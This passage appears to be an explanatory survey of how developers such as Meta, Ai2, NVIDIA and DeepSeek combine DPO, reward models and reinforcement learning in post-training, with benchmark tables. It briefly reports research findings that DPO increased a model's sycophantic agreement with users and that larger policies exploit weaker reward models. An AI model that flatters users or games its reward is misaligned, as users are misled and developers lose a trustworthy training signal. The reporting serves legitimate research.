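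Meta chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3 a year later, partly to save compute. In each of six rounds, the developers trained a reward model, sampled several responses to every prompt and used the reward model to select the best. They fine-tuned on the selected responses and then ran DPO. The best models from each round generated the responses for the next. Llama 3's training included no online reinforcement learning, but it used a reward model in every round, so the pipeline was mixed rather than purely reward-free.

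### Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) simplified the sequence for Tülu 3 in November 2024. Lambert, who worked on the project, describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, DPO on about a million preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DPO mainly improved conversation, and the last stage improved core skills such as maths.

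Ai2 used the same order for its next model, OLMo 2, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama 3.1 models trained with the Tülu 3 recipe. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers tried five learning rates for DPO alone.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the three stages but gave a new reason for DPO. Ettinger and colleagues note that most developers of reasoning models saw preference training mainly as a way to match human values and tastes, and had left it out. They used it to improve reasoning after imitation had stopped helping. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from Qwen3 32B, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired such answers with ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO, the average rose to 72.9.

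Ettinger and colleagues treated the stronger model's answer in each of these pairs as the preferred one, without having a person or judge model compare the answers. The result is therefore evidence that DPO can learn from a contrast in quality, but not that it learns human preferences well.

They also tested whether DPO still helped when reinforcement learning followed it. The table gives results for the 7B reasoning model, with an average over ten benchmarks.

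| Training | Average | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | IFEval (exact instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

Running DPO and then reinforcement learning gave the best average score, but each score comes from a single run. Adding reinforcement learning also lowered the DPO model's scores on three of the ten benchmarks, including both coding tests. This is one of the few published ablations of a developer's own pipeline, and it supports running DPO first. It doesn't compare reward-based with reward-free methods, because no version used a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as DPO.

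Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, shows more clearly what each stage changed.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar exact instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced all of the gain on AlpacaEval, and reinforcement learning then reversed more than a third of it, even though about 29% of the prompts in the reinforcement learning dataset for the Instruct models were general chat. For these prompts, a judge model, usually Qwen3 32B, scored each answer between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues did not train this judge on preference data, so the reinforcement learning stage falls outside the strict definition of a reward-based method.

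The reinforcement learning stage uses a modified GRPO with no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues found that removing the penalty allowed larger updates without causing over-optimisation. However, when they trained only on IFEval-style instructions, they saw a related problem in which AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Mixing in other tasks prevented this. The equivalence proofs for PPO and DPO assume a KL-penalised objective, so they don't apply to this stage.

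Benchmark averages can also miss side effects of preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Half of the 250,000 pairs described in the paper contrasted a strong model's response with a weak model's, and GPT judged the other half. Training only on the strong-weak pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs, so the effect depends on the data as well as on DPO.

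### NVIDIA's generative reward models

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, RLHF with a reward model, and then another round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Both kinds of reinforcement learning used GRPO.

The reward model is generative, meaning it writes out its reasoning before scoring. It reads two responses to the same prompt, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. NVIDIA's developers trained it with reinforcement learning on preference data, including votes from Chatbot Arena, and rewarded it for matching the labels. They cite evidence that generative reward models generalise better than ordinary Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit.

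InstructGPT's reward model was about a thirtieth the size of its policy, but the relative sizes have since reversed. Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for any token, while its reward model has 235 billion, with 22 billion active. Scoring a token therefore takes about seven times as much arithmetic as generating one, not counting the reasoning the reward model generates.

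Comparing every pair among 16 responses would take 120 calls to this model for each prompt. The developers instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 calls. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces any bias from the order. Its reward is the average of its two scores. The ranking breaks ties. For example, if two responses both get 4 for helpfulness and the ranking is 2, which favours the first, their scores become 4 + (3.5 − 2) = 5.5 and 4 + (2 − 3.5) = 2.5.

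The policy's responses grew longer during RLHF, mostly because of longer reasoning traces, although the reward model received only the final answers. The developers added a bonus for responses that were short compared with others to the same prompt, and a further bonus for the shortest response if it was also among the best. Response length fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a closely related recipe with the same type of reward model and the same length controls. Its developers went back to comparing all pairs of responses to get a higher-quality training signal.

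*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies are better at exploiting errors in a reward model, especially a smaller or less capable one. Reasoning before scoring reduced the problem but did not remove it, so NVIDIA trained a stronger reward model for the larger Ultra, starting from Ultra's own fine-tuned checkpoint and using more data.

This reward model can also judge by written principles. After each round of RLHF, the developers looked for weaknesses in the policy and collected data to correct them. They could change the principles without retraining the reward model, a practical advantage over standard DPO.

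### Many rounds and specialist teachers

With reasoning models, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became the largest part of many training recipes. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, as the clearest documented example. Its developers began with a small amount of supervised training on reasoning, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems. They next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples and ended with reinforcement learning that combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Lambert writes that the larger Qwen 3 models follow a similar recipe.

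In 2026 several developers started to train specialist models separately and combine them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response, and the specialist for that subject, called the teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the training signal is log(0.4/0.2), about 0.69, so the token becomes more likely. If the teacher's probability is lower than the student's, the signal is negative. The student trains on its own fresh samples and gets feedback on every token, and this stage uses no reward model.

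NVIDIA distilled more than ten teacher models into Nemotron 3 Ultra, including one for chat that it had trained with several rounds of RLHF. Human preferences therefore reached Ultra indirectly, through the reward model and then the chat teacher. On Multi-Challenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, Ultra scored 53.3 after fine-tuning, 60.3 after reinforcement learning and 63.8 after two rounds of distillation. These scores don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Ultra learned from all the teachers together.

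Lambert and Timbers trace this approach to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 and list DeepSeek V4 among the models that use it. They suggest that it spread partly because mixing many tasks in one reinforcement learning run can make some skills worse. Training separate specialists also lets teams work in parallel.

Other developers kept a more sequential process. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Lambert and Timbers list supervised fine-tuning on text, followed by joint reinforcement learning on text and images. GLM-5 was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general ability. Microsoft combined three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1 through supervised fine-tuning instead of on-policy distillation.

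Developers still use DPO, but at different stages of training. In *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on a family of Hebrew models, the ordinary chat models get a full epoch of DPO after supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning models get only 30 steps of DPO after GRPO, with 144 pairs per step (4,320 in total). This short DPO stage corrects the reasoning models' behaviour, whereas in Olmo 3 DPO prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

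The table compares the main recipes. "None listed" means the published description includes no such stage, and a dash means it includes no reason for the choice.

| Developer and model | Date | Direct stage | Reward-model stage | Checkable-reward stage | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | March 2022 | None | PPO | None | – |
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | None listed | Rejection sampling, then PPO | None listed | – |
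| Meta, Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO in each round | Selects responses for fine-tuning | None listed | DPO needs less compute than PPO |
| Ai2, Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO | None listed | After DPO | DPO for chat, reinforcement learning for core skills |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | None listed | Part of final reinforcement learning | Main stage, and part of the final one | – |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | December 2025 | DPO | None; a prompted judge scores chat | After DPO | DPO helps when imitation no longer does |
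| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | None listed | GRPO | Before and after RLHF | Generative reward models are harder to exploit |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | None listed | None listed | Joint text and image training | – |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-5 | February 2026 | None listed | None listed | Reasoning and agentic stages | – |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | None listed | Several rounds for the chat teacher | Before distillation, and for several teachers | Large policies exploit weaker reward models |

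Newer recipes that name an algorithm use GRPO or its variants instead of PPO, but developers still use learned reward models for chat. DPO is most prominent in the open Ai2 models. Among the recipes from 2025 and 2026, only the one for Dicta-LM's ordinary chat models uses DPO as the sole stage after supervised fine-tuning.

Lambert (2026) describes modern post-training as a loop in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November. The current model generates new responses, a reward model or judge scores them, and developers update the model with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling, then start another round. The same developer can use reward-based methods in one round and reward-free methods in another, so a company may not use only one type.

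### Adoption as evidence

These reports show that both reward-based and reward-free methods can work at a large scale. Meta used DPO on models with up to 405 billion parameters, and NVIDIA ran repeated RLHF with a learned reward model on its largest Nemotron. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose post-training relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore be stable and affordable enough for large models, at least for developers with enough resources.

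Adoption is much weaker evidence about which family gives better results. A description of one recipe doesn't show how the same model would have turned out with a different method. Ai2 ran a controlled comparison in 2024, in which Ivison and colleagues trained DPO policies and PPO's reward models on the same preferences. PPO did slightly better on average, but Ai2 still used DPO in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so a developer may not choose the method that scores higher. A model's success may also come more from its base model, data or compute than from its preference method. Developers mostly describe the recipe that produced the released model, so readers can easily miss the methods that failed along the way.

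The reports are also not independent. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses the RLHF dataset, reward model and length controls from Nemotron 3 Nano, and OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both follow Tülu 3. Treating each model as a separate choice of method would count the same decision several times.

The choice of method can also depend on existing infrastructure. A developer without a reinforcement learning system has to build one before using PPO or GRPO, which makes DPO attractive. A developer that already runs reinforcement learning on maths and code can add chat prompts by adding a reward model or judge. Lambert's talk cites estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. For companies that use this much compute on reinforcement learning anyway, the savings from DPO may hardly matter.

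Lambert thinks the better explanation for why reinforcement learning keeps winning is that its updates "generally help the model a lot", but admits that this is hard to quantify. His judgement is informed by training models with both DPO and reinforcement learning. It also covers reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where there may be no learned reward model.

Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them, and that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. Outsiders can't tell how many of those rounds use a direct loss, a reward model or both, so most public information about these choices comes from developers that release their models' weights.
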